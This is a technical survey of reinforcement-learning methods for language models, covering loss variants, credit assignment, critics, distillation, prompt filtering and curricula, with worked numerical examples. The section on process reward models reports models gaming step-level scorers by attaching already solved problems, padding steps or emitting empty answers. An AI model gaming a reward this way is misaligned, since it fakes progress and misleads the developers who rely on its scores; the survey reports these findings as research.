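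MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics data with CISPO, DAPO and GRPO, and compared the results on AIME 2024. CISPO matched DAPO's score in half the training steps and beat both DAPO and GRPO at an equal number of steps. Since CISPO used DAPO's prompt filter and length penalty, the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the loss. MiniMax also used CISPO to train its own 456-billion-parameter model on 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks (roughly 258,000 GPU-hours, at a rental cost of $534,700). That run shows that CISPO works in a large model, but MiniMax measured the twofold speedup on the 32B model.

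### Later variants

Several successors compromise between token ratios and rollout ratios. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines the two, on the grounds that GSPO's single ratio blurs the differences between tokens and that its tight limits can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) works on segments of each rollout, divided according to the model's uncertainty. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) revises GSPO to remove an effect of response length.

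Other researchers set target probabilities for the sampled responses and move the model towards them, instead of starting from the clipped ratio. On a toy problem with 100 possible actions, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that this converged faster than GRPO, which levelled off at a higher error. The problem has no long rollouts, so it doesn't test the conditions that GSPO and CISPO were meant to handle. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a similar idea on models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama families. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it beat a policy-gradient baseline in all four families. The gains were steadiest when each problem allowed 64 attempts, which does not necessarily mean an equal improvement on the first attempt.

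Such results can depend on how the methods are compared. *Target Policy Optimization* compares methods both at an equal number of prompts and at an equal number of rollouts. With equal prompts, a method that samples eight rollouts per prompt uses eight times as many rollouts as a method that samples one, so its lead can vanish when the number of rollouts is equal. Baselines can also differ from the methods they are named after. *CE-GPPO* (2025) ran CISPO as a baseline with both limits set to 0.2, whereas MiniMax had used no effective lower limit and tuned the upper one.

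### Plain baselines and independent tests

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with GSPO's clipping, once with the rollout ratios as weights and once without them. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from choosing which rollouts to drop rather than from the weighting. This is unsurprising, because GSPO's clipping limits are so tight that nearly every weight is within a fraction of a percent of 1. The paper calls the test preliminary, but it had already reached the same conclusion about GRPO's token ratios.

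If a developer makes only one update per batch, the ratios all equal 1 and clipping never applies, apart from small numerical differences between the rollout and training software. GRPO, DAPO and CISPO then differ only in how they average and normalise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two simpler versions of GRPO in this setting. One learned only from correct rollouts, which is the plain policy gradient with a baseline of zero, and the other learned only from wrong ones. Both matched standard GRPO on first-attempt accuracy and levelled off similarly, although the paper notes that an earlier study had found learning from wrong answers alone to be superior.

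DAPO's figures show how much can depend on the baseline. Yu and colleagues' first GRPO run scored 30, while DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same base model scored 47. The runs differed in data, settings and length of training, which together accounted for the 17-point gap. By comparison, DAPO's changes to the loss added 3 points. Most of an improvement over a weak GRPO run may therefore be gains that a good GRPO run would also achieve.

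The results are also uncertain because the main tests of DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO and CISPO all used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 are unusually sensitive to the template, the fixed text placed around each question. Before any RL, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with the template used for DeepSeek's R1. Training that starts with an unsuitable template can therefore show a large gain just by restoring what the model could already do.

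### The typical size of the gain

In these experiments, changing the loss alone at most roughly doubled speed or added a few points to the final score. The largest gain with a clear figure is CISPO's doubling of speed, measured on one base model and one benchmark. If it held at large scale, it would equal about six months of compute growth at the fourfold yearly rate. The asymmetric clip and token average in DAPO added 3 points, and Dr. GRPO shortened rollouts at similar accuracy. GSPO improved stability, which is harder to express as a multiple. The losses may also rank differently in long runs.

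Keeping up the old pace would take about eight such doublings a year, and better handling of ratios and clipping is unlikely to provide them. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO all address the damage from making several updates on one batch while the model changes. Even a perfect correction would only make the sixteenth update on a batch as useful as the first, so the possible gain is limited.

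## Experiments on credit assignment and denser learning signals

Even with a better update rule, each rollout still gets only one score. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore pushes decisive deductions, routine algebra and stylistic filler in the same direction. Researchers have tried to work out which steps mattered, or to replace the single score with feedback on every token. The gain from either approach has to justify the extra compute it takes.

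### How much a reward can teach

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares how much information a model can learn from pre-training and from RL. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of pre-training text, the amount needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. The context usually makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that the model can learn about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

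For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek's R1, which used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each competition problem. Each attempt provides at most one bit, so this is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guesses that a rollout needs about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. He concludes that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does. His figures for long rollouts imply 30,000 to 3 million times less information per token, so the lower end of his range presumably applies to shorter tasks.

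A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits on average when the model succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred.

A constant shortfall would only shift RL's scaling curve to the right. But Ord later remarked that the shortfall can grow as rollouts get longer during training, which also flattens the curve. R1's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during its run.

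However, Ord's figures are upper limits on how much information a model could learn, not measures of how useful it is, and he gives reasons to discount them. Much of the information in pre-training text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while information about whether a model succeeded at a task is almost always useful for that task. By his count, RL added very little information to the weights of reasoning models, yet it greatly improved their mathematics. Ord suspects that the lack of information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than the depth. A signal with a thousand times as many bits would therefore not necessarily make RL a thousand times more efficient.

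### Locating a faulty step by branching

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 coat and then adds 10% sales tax. The customer pays $66, but a model answers $68. To find the mistake, the training program can go back to a point in the rollout, let the model continue from there several times, and count how often it gets the right answer. This share estimates the value of that point, and the change in value across a step is the step's advantage. With eight fresh rollouts from each point, the results might be:

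| Step of the rollout | Right answers from here | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 of 8 | |
| 1. The discount is $20 | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| 2. The reduced price is $60 | 6 of 8 | +0.25 |
| 3. The tax is 10% of $80, or $8 | 1 of 8 | −0.625 |
| 4. The total is $68 | none (finished) | −0.125 |

Branching after step 2, the midpoint, shows that the first two steps were sound. Branching after step 3 then shows that the error is in step 3, since the model rarely recovers from there. Without branching, and with the same baseline of 0.5, every step would get an advantage of −0.5, including the two correct ones. The advantages in the table also add up to −0.5, so branching only changes how that total is divided among the steps.

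Eight rollouts are enough to find a large mistake but not a small one. The standard error of the difference between two eight-rollout estimates is about 0.2, so the +0.25 for step 2 could easily be chance.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's value network with this method. It used nine fresh rollouts per reasoning step to train models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and kept all other settings as tuned for PPO. Generating the rollouts made each training iteration up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer training steps with the small model and 2.8 times fewer with the large one. Including the time spent on branching, it reached that accuracy 3.0 times faster with the small model and 1.51 times faster with the large one.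 It also finished with higher accuracy than both PPO and GRPO.

A 1.5-fold gain is equivalent to about three and a half months of compute growth at the fourfold yearly rate. The gain could be smaller for today's models, because branching takes more compute as rollouts get longer. Starting $K$ fresh rollouts at each of $L$ equal steps takes as much generation as $K(L+1)/2$ full rollouts. For the coat problem, that is 20 full rollouts, which take as many FLOP as generating and training on five ordinary rollouts. Starting nine rollouts at each of 100 steps takes as much generation as about 450 full rollouts. A developer can group tokens into fewer, longer steps, but then the method locates mistakes less precisely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that feeding the text back in may not restore the model's exact state. For an agent that has edited files, the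 program has to restore the files as well.

VinePPO uses the fresh rollouts only to estimate values and then discards them, whereas tree methods also train on them. In *TreeRL* (2025), rollouts share their early steps and split at later ones, and the value of a step is the fraction of correct answers among all the rollouts that pass through it. Tree methods differ mainly in where the rollouts split. According to *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), TreeRL splits them at tokens where the model is uncertain, while other methods split them between reasoning steps or at the end of the model's thinking.

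Sharing early steps between rollouts saves some generation but little total compute. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), four rollouts each fork into two new continuations, which makes 12 scored rollouts per prompt. If the forks are halfway along, the model generates only as many tokens as in eight full rollouts. The update still processes all 12 in full, so by the usual rule of thumb forking saves about 8% of the FLOP that 12 separate rollouts would use. If generation takes 70% of chip time, it saves about 23% of the time. The credit information therefore takes little extra compute, but it is noisier because each branch leads to only a few answers. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the baseline within one tree unreliable for this reason and combined it with a comparison across trees.

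### Value functions that predict success

A value network, or critic, tries to predict what branching would measure. It gives an estimate for every token without any fresh rollouts. If $V(s_t)$ is its estimate after $t$ tokens, the usual way to calculate advantages is

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is zero until the last token and $V$ is zero after it. With $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is the change in estimated value, as in the coat problem. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the final reward minus the estimate at that token. A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies more on the critic being right.

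Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic was often wrong. They ran 256 fresh rollouts from each point to get nearly exact values, then measured how often the critic picked the best of five possible next steps. For most of training it did little better than chance, even though the network looked well trained on the standard diagnostic. This may explain why GRPO loses so little by dropping the critic.

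Critics also require a lot of compute and memory. A critic as large as the policy uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to make predictions and 6 to train, which doubles the usual total of 8. It also needs its own memory, 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model in Kazemnejad and colleagues' setup. Smaller critics need less of both, but *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that a single small critic did worse than a full-sized one. Several small critics together did better than classic PPO on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead has the critic reason in text before it gives an estimate, which presumably makes each estimate take much more compute.

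Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that critics can work in large models, in *S3AC*. They first trained the critic on rollouts from models of different strengths, so that it had long, correct answers to learn from. With a 397-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks after 1,200 updates, against 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. With a 35-billion-parameter model, it averaged 80.5 against 76.4 on seven benchmarks, but in that experiment the critic also chose the prompts, so better credit assignment may explain only part of the gain.

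Shen and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of updates, or by each run's best checkpoint, and not at equal compute. They train the critic twice on every batch. If the critic is as large as the policy, this raises compute from about 8 FLOP per parameter per token to about 22, not counting the critic's initial training. GRPO with almost three times the compute might have closed much of the 2.2-point gap. But a critic also provides a baseline without a group of rollouts, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in each group. The 35-billion-parameter model did just as well with one rollout per prompt (80.9) as with eight.

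Whether a critic pays for itself depends on the number of rollouts in each update, as Wei, Pu and colleagues found in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026). A critic makes the gradient less noisy, but its errors also turn the gradient in the wrong direction. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between a method's average gradient and the true one, $\nu$ the amount of noise relative to the signal, and $B$ the number of rollouts per update. The expected similarity between one update and the true gradient is roughly

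$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose that PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 100 rollouts per update, PPO reaches 0.57 and GRPO 0.45. With 1,600, GRPO overtakes PPO, 0.89 to 0.78, because more rollouts reduce the noise but not the critic's error.

Wei and colleagues' results from more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, broadly fit this pattern. On short mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO began to outperform PPO at 1,024 rollouts per update when PPO relied heavily on its critic, and matched PPO at 256 when PPO relied on the critic only lightly. On terminal tasks with up to 65,536 tokens of context, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 rollouts per update, the largest number they tried, though they ran each setting only once on these tasks. Once the two methods performed equally well, GRPO needed less compute.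 For comparison, DAPO used 512 rollouts per update.

Critics therefore seem to add little in large runs on short problems, but they may add more as tasks get longer. Wei and colleagues show that the upper bound on the noise of a plain policy gradient grows in proportion to rollout length, so GRPO could need proportionally more rollouts per update. In their longest simulated robotics task, a lightly used critic still performed best at 65,536 rollouts per update. If this carries over to language models, better credit assignment would be one of the few improvements that become more valuable with scale.

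### Reward models that score steps

A process reward model scores each step of a rollout. According to Yang and colleagues, the earliest large example was trained on human labels for every reasoning step. Later researchers generated the labels by running new rollouts from each step, so the branching is done once, in advance. These labels are often worse than human ones.

A process reward model's scores become part of the reward, which makes them riskier than a critic's estimates. In the coat problem, the advantages always add up to the true reward minus the starting value, so the language model can't gain overall by reaching points that merely look promising. With a process reward model, the language model can raise its total reward by writing steps that score well, whether or not they help.

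Models have found many ways to exploit reward models that score individual steps. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained an agent against a scorer that had learned from 10,000 rollouts. The agent's step scores kept rising, while its success rate peaked and then fell. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not help, because all their scores rose together. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models attached an already solved problem to a failed attempt and got full marks. When the average step score counted for 40% of the reward, they wrote more and more steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), models drifted towards empty or nonsensical answers, or stopped after a single step. A change to the reward model got rid of the trivial answers, but the model being trained then wrote its whole solution as one long step.

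A scorer that resists this can still be useful. Training with one *ScalePRM* variant, which reasoned in text before scoring and took the steps into account, outperformed training on true right-or-wrong rewards on every benchmark in the comparison. A more cautious approach uses the step scores to select rollouts instead of rewarding them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps only rollouts whose step scores agree with the final result. This is safer because every score is still checked against the true reward, but it discards some of the extra information.

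### Rubrics and written feedback

For the many tasks with no single right answer, a judge model can score responses against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Ten independent yes-or-no criteria could provide up to ten bits per rollout instead of one. That gain is small compared with a shortfall of a thousand times or more, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a very fine-grained score. A rubric score also still applies to the whole rollout. If the judge is as large as the policy, reading each rollout once adds about a quarter to the FLOP, and more if the judge reasons before answering. The policy can also learn to exploit the judge, as it can a process reward model.

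Written feedback can contain much more. The sentence "you calculated the tax on the original price" identifies the faulty step in the coat problem and shows how to fix it. But the policy gradient uses only a number, so training on the sentence requires converting it into a signal for each token. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a judge's comments to a second model, the teacher, and trains the first model towards the teacher's token probabilities.

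### Distillation from a stronger teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a rollout and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6. One forward pass over the finished text gives all of the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher doesn't have to generate anything. The student can also learn from unfinished rollouts, because the signal doesn't depend on a final answer.

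On-policy distillation has the largest reported compute savings of any method in this area. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose 8-billion-parameter model started at 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In the lab's own replication, a similar model went from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70% by training on solutions written by a teacher would have taken 9 to 30 times the compute, though it extrapolated that figure from a smaller run. Running the teacher took about as many FLOP as running and updating the student.

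To compare the two signals more directly, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model by RL and then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. Each step also used less compute because the rollouts were shorter and the batches smaller, so the copy needed 50 to 100 times less compute in total.

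But the lab had to run the RL first. If that run took 100 units of compute, making the copy took one or two more, so copying didn't reduce the compute needed to produce the first model with the new skill. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that RL spends most of its compute searching for strategies, and that teaching a strategy to another model takes little compute once one model has found it. Another of its experiments supports this. A student trained on a single prompt, with 5,120 rollouts, came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. The student can't have learned much mathematics from one problem, so it probably learned an approach it could already almost carry out.

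Distillation is therefore much more useful for catching up with the strongest models than for surpassing them, because the savings in the Qwen comparison depended on a stronger teacher, and the strongest model has none. A leading developer can still save compute, for example by training a small model from a large one or by using last year's model to give a new base model a head start. It could also train separate specialists by RL and combine them into one model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that several recent models use distillation and that their developers give the same reason, which is that it provides feedback on every token instead of one number per attempt. These uses save the compute needed to repeat old RL. They don't reduce the compute needed to find new strategies, though a developer could put the savings into more RL.

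### Self-distillation from feedback

Self-distillation tries to do without the stronger teacher. The model attempts a task, and a copy of it then reads the same attempt together with something the first did not have, such as the correct solution, an error message or a judge's comments. The copy acts as the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a version called SDPO. As *DemoPSD* (2026) writes it, the method minimises

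$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \|\ \text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)\right],$$

where $f$ is the extra information and KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. In the coat problem, a copy that knows the answer is $66 should find "10% of $80" unlikely, so the penalty would fall on step 3. The second reading adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 8, or a quarter. That is far cheaper than branching, provided that the feedback itself costs little. In *MulFeRL* (2026), the comments come from GPT-4o, so a stronger outside model is still involved.

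Self-distillation has a serious problem with long reasoning. In *SIPO* (2026), GRPO averaged 57.3 on mathematics benchmarks. Adding a self-distillation term lowered the best result to 42.6, barely above the untrained model, and the reward fell throughout training. On science questions and tool use, where answers are short, the same combination scored 71.2, slightly above SIPO's own method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a faster collapse, in which SDPO reduced an 8-billion-parameter base model's score to zero within 20 steps.

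A likely cause is that the informed copy already has the answer and doesn't need to search for it. It therefore gives low probability to words like "wait" and "hmm", which models use when they start to check their work. The student learns to stop checking even though it doesn't have the answer. The signal can also be too weak. *PR-OPD* (2026) found that hints from earlier attempts helped an agent act better but barely changed the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its old rollouts, which are all that the student learns from.

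SIPO avoids the collapse by comparing two informed copies, one given a correct answer and one an incorrect answer, and using the difference to adjust the ordinary reward. Because both copies are given an answer, the habit of not checking largely cancels out. SIPO averaged 58.3 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for GRPO. That gain is very small next to the 50-to-100-fold saving that Thinking Machines Lab measured with a teacher already trained by RL. That teacher had learned how to solve the problems, while an informed copy of the student has only been given an answer to one of them. Self-distillation may do better where the feedback explains what went wrong, as a program's error message often does.

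## Experiments on exploration and the choice of training tasks

When every rollout on a prompt gets the same pass-or-fail reward, the update rule has no credit to assign, regardless of how it divides credit within a rollout. How often this happens depends on which tasks the developer picks and how varied the model's attempts are.

### How often a prompt gives no signal

If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, all of them get the same score with probability

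$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | No signal with 8 rollouts | No signal with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 99% of the time is as likely to be wasted as one it solves 1% of the time. More rollouts per prompt reduce this chance, but 64 rollouts take eight times the compute of 8.

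Extra rollouts also don't make a hard prompt an efficient use of compute. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) proved in *SPEED-RL* that with $N$ rollouts on a prompt with success rate $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is at most $4Np(1-p)$ when $p$ is below a quarter or above three quarters. Compute also grows in proportion to $N$, so the limit on signal per unit of compute depends only on $p(1-p)$. That limit is about nine times lower at a success rate of 1% than at 10%.

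Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common in the usual training sets. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from DAPO's mathematics data and had two Qwen2.5-Math models attempt each one 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 50 attempts on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%.

### Filtering out useless prompts

If a share $z$ of rollouts contributes nothing to learning, a filter that removed them without using any compute would make training $1/(1-z)$ times as efficient. Removing a useless third of the rollouts would make training 1.5 times as efficient, and a threefold gain would require two-thirds of them to be useless.

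DAPO's filter, which raised the score more than any other change in its recipe, discards a prompt only after generating all of its rollouts. It therefore saves no generation time, and generation took more than two-thirds of the training time in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs. A survey by Yu and colleagues describes two filters designed to act earlier. GRESO skips some prompts before generating any rollouts, based on their past results, and DOTS measures difficulty on a small reference set of prompts and estimates the difficulty of other prompts from their similarity to that set.

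SPEED, the method in *SPEED-RL*, first generates four to eight rollouts for each prompt. If they all get the same score, it drops the prompt. Otherwise, it generates the rest, up to 24 in total. To keep the chips busy, it screens the next batch of prompts while it finishes the current one.

The four-rollout screen is crude. It rejects a prompt with a 10% success rate about 66% of the time, although a full set of 24 rollouts would contain at least one success 92% of the time. SPEED therefore moves training towards easier prompts as well as away from useless ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible model under SPEED is still one that solves every prompt, but the shift may well change how soon the model learns the hard ones.

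### Curricula that track the model

A curriculum chooses or orders tasks by difficulty. Since difficulty changes as the model improves, recent methods estimate it during training.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CurES*, draw each prompt with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\tau}\right).$$

The square root is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. A smaller $\tau$ strengthens the preference for medium difficulty. CurES also gives more rollouts to prompts of medium difficulty. It splits the data into 15 parts, starts each part with four rollouts per prompt to estimate $p$, and refines the estimate with every later result.

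*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) describes a method that needs no extra rollouts. It buffers prompts whose success rate in ordinary training falls between 25% and 75%, then draws up to three quarters of each later batch from the buffer, starting with the prompts closest to 50%. A prompt has to rest for 10 steps between uses and leaves the buffer after 15. The current model generates new rollouts each time, so training stays on-policy, unlike in methods that replay whole rollouts.

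| Method | Gain in speed | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| SPEED | Reaches target accuracies 3.3 times faster on average (from 1.1 to 6.1) | About the same. In a rerun by Zeng and colleagues, 41.3 against GRPO's 41.6 (1.5B model) and 48.8 against 47.6 (7B) |
| CurES | Reaches GRPO's best score on MATH500 in 5.5 times fewer steps | 44.9 against GRPO's 41.6 (1.5B) and 52.4 against 47.6 (7B), averaged over eight benchmarks |
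| Prompt Replay | Faster early gains | Levels off early, and the baseline catches up |

A gain of 3.3 would equal about ten months of compute growth at the fourfold yearly rate. SPEED achieved a gain of about 3 even against DAPO, which already filters its prompts. However, in September 2025 Zhang and colleagues warned on the preprint that an issue in it was under investigation and that its results and conclusions might change, so the speed-up needs independent confirmation. Their project page still gives a speed-up of two to six times and does not carry the warning.

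Zeng and colleagues also ran CurES with REINFORCE++, another update rule without a critic, and the results were less uniform than with GRPO. CurES raised the small model's average by 8.3 points but left the 7-billion-parameter model 0.6 points below the baseline, and it reached the baseline's best score only 1.75 times faster. Measuring speed in training steps also leaves out the rollouts that CurES uses to estimate difficulty at the start of each part.

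Prompt Replay's early lead disappeared in all three experiments, which used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. In two, Baroian and Berger ran the baseline for longer, and it levelled off about 2 points higher. They suspect they reused prompts too aggressively and the model overfitted to a small set. In one experiment, the longer rollouts required twice as many GPUs for generation. These GPUs were partly idle during updates, so generating fewer useless rollouts no longer saved time.

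*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) orders the training prompts into a curriculum using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations down into more interpretable parts. The curriculum improved final accuracy and speed over GRPO, and the full method did the same for DAPO. Adding features from the responses raised final accuracy further, but the model didn't reach the target scores any sooner (543 steps on average, against 533 with prompt features alone).

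The evidence that curricula speed up training is stronger than the evidence that they raise final scores. These runs are too short to show how a curriculum affects the highest score a long run can reach.

### Why a model's attempts become alike

Choosing good prompts doesn't help for long if the model stops trying different things. Researchers measure variety by entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token:

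$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log \pi_\theta(v),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. It tends to fall during RL, which is how rollouts became nearly identical in the GRPO runs that led to DAPO.

Part of the cause is that the policy gradient favours whatever the model already does often. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time and by drawing a diagram 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn the same reward, but algebra appears in four times as many rollouts, so it is reinforced four times as much. If we treat each method as a single choice, one gradient step of size 1 raises algebra to about 50% and the diagram to only about 11%. In a group of eight rollouts, the diagram also has a 43% chance of never appearing, in which case it isn't reinforced. If the next problem needs a diagram, the model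 is now less likely to try one relative to algebra.

### What exploration methods do

Exploration means trying behaviour that currently looks less promising, in case it turns out better. Yang and colleagues list several ways to encourage it in language models, including temperature sampling, entropy regularisation, intrinsic motivation, tree search and curricula.

The simplest way to increase exploration is to raise the sampling temperature. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each of the model's probabilities to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them, which flattens the distribution when $\tau$ is above 1. At a temperature of 2, a token with a probability of 10% and only one alternative rises to 25%. But this affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense, so a long rollout at high temperature contains more mistakes.

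Entropy regularisation adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, which rewards the model for staying uncertain. DAPO's higher clip limit has a similar aim, since it lets rare tokens gain probability faster. Novelty bonuses act on whole lines of reasoning. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, a method called Evol-RL rewards rollouts whose reasoning differs in meaning from the others, but only if they reach the right answer, because a model can easily produce different reasoning by making mistakes.

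Researchers disagree about whether higher entropy is better. Yu and colleagues describe one group that trains models to become more certain, because they think a pre-trained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and fails mainly through unlucky sampling. The other group argues that this makes the model settle too early on what it can already do. Each side may be right about different tasks. Making a model more certain probably helps if it already solves a problem 60% of the time, but at 0.1% it would mostly become more certain of wrong answers.

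More variety alone does little for problems that the model almost never solves. Even if it triples the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts rises only from 1.6% to 4.7%.

Hints and partial solutions can raise the model's chance of success far more. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the prompt includes the first nine steps, the model succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, the developer can withhold the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. Researchers call this a reverse curriculum. The model's chance of success never falls far below one half, so the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of doubling with each one. However, the method requires an existing solution,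 so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

### Whether RL finds new strategies

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Increasing k can reverse the ranking of two models on pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If RL raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

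Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. As one training run progressed, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. They also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning that the RL-trained models produced.

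Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. Of the 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model solved, it reasoned correctly at least once on 24. Results were similar in coding, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

In one comparison, six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, performed similarly. With all six, the trained model's pass@1 remained far below the base model's pass@256. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, let models solve problems they could not solve before.

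The best evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They wrote programming puzzles based on an old Flash game, in a programming language they invented, so that no model could have seen the solutions in pre-training. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was very probably below about 0.02%.

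Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as the zero-signal formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests its program passed. This gave it something to learn from, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then went back to the pass-or-fail reward, starting from the partly trained model. For about 450 more steps, it solved less than 1% of problems, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. At 768 rollouts per step, those 450 steps used about 346,000 rollouts with hardly any visible progress, and a developer who judged the run by its score would probably have stopped it.

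The model could apply what it had learned to harder versions of familiar tasks, and in another family of problems it could combine skills it had practised separately. It did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can sharpen a model's existing skills or discover new ones, depending on the reward, the data mix and the difficulty of the tasks. They also cite ProRL, a longer training run that improved a model on puzzles where its base model had done badly.

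Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a small amount of outside help. They sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them, up to 256. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 just beyond its reach, and continued with ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RL left it 0.5 points below. Pass@1 also improved for every model.

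This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a teacher can add new strategies, and it shows that very few solutions can be enough, perhaps 60 over the three rounds. But sorting the problems took up to 768 rollouts per problem in each round, because Cai and colleagues repeated the test three times. For 1,000 problems, that is up to 768,000 rollouts per round, about as many as in 94 of DAPO's batches.

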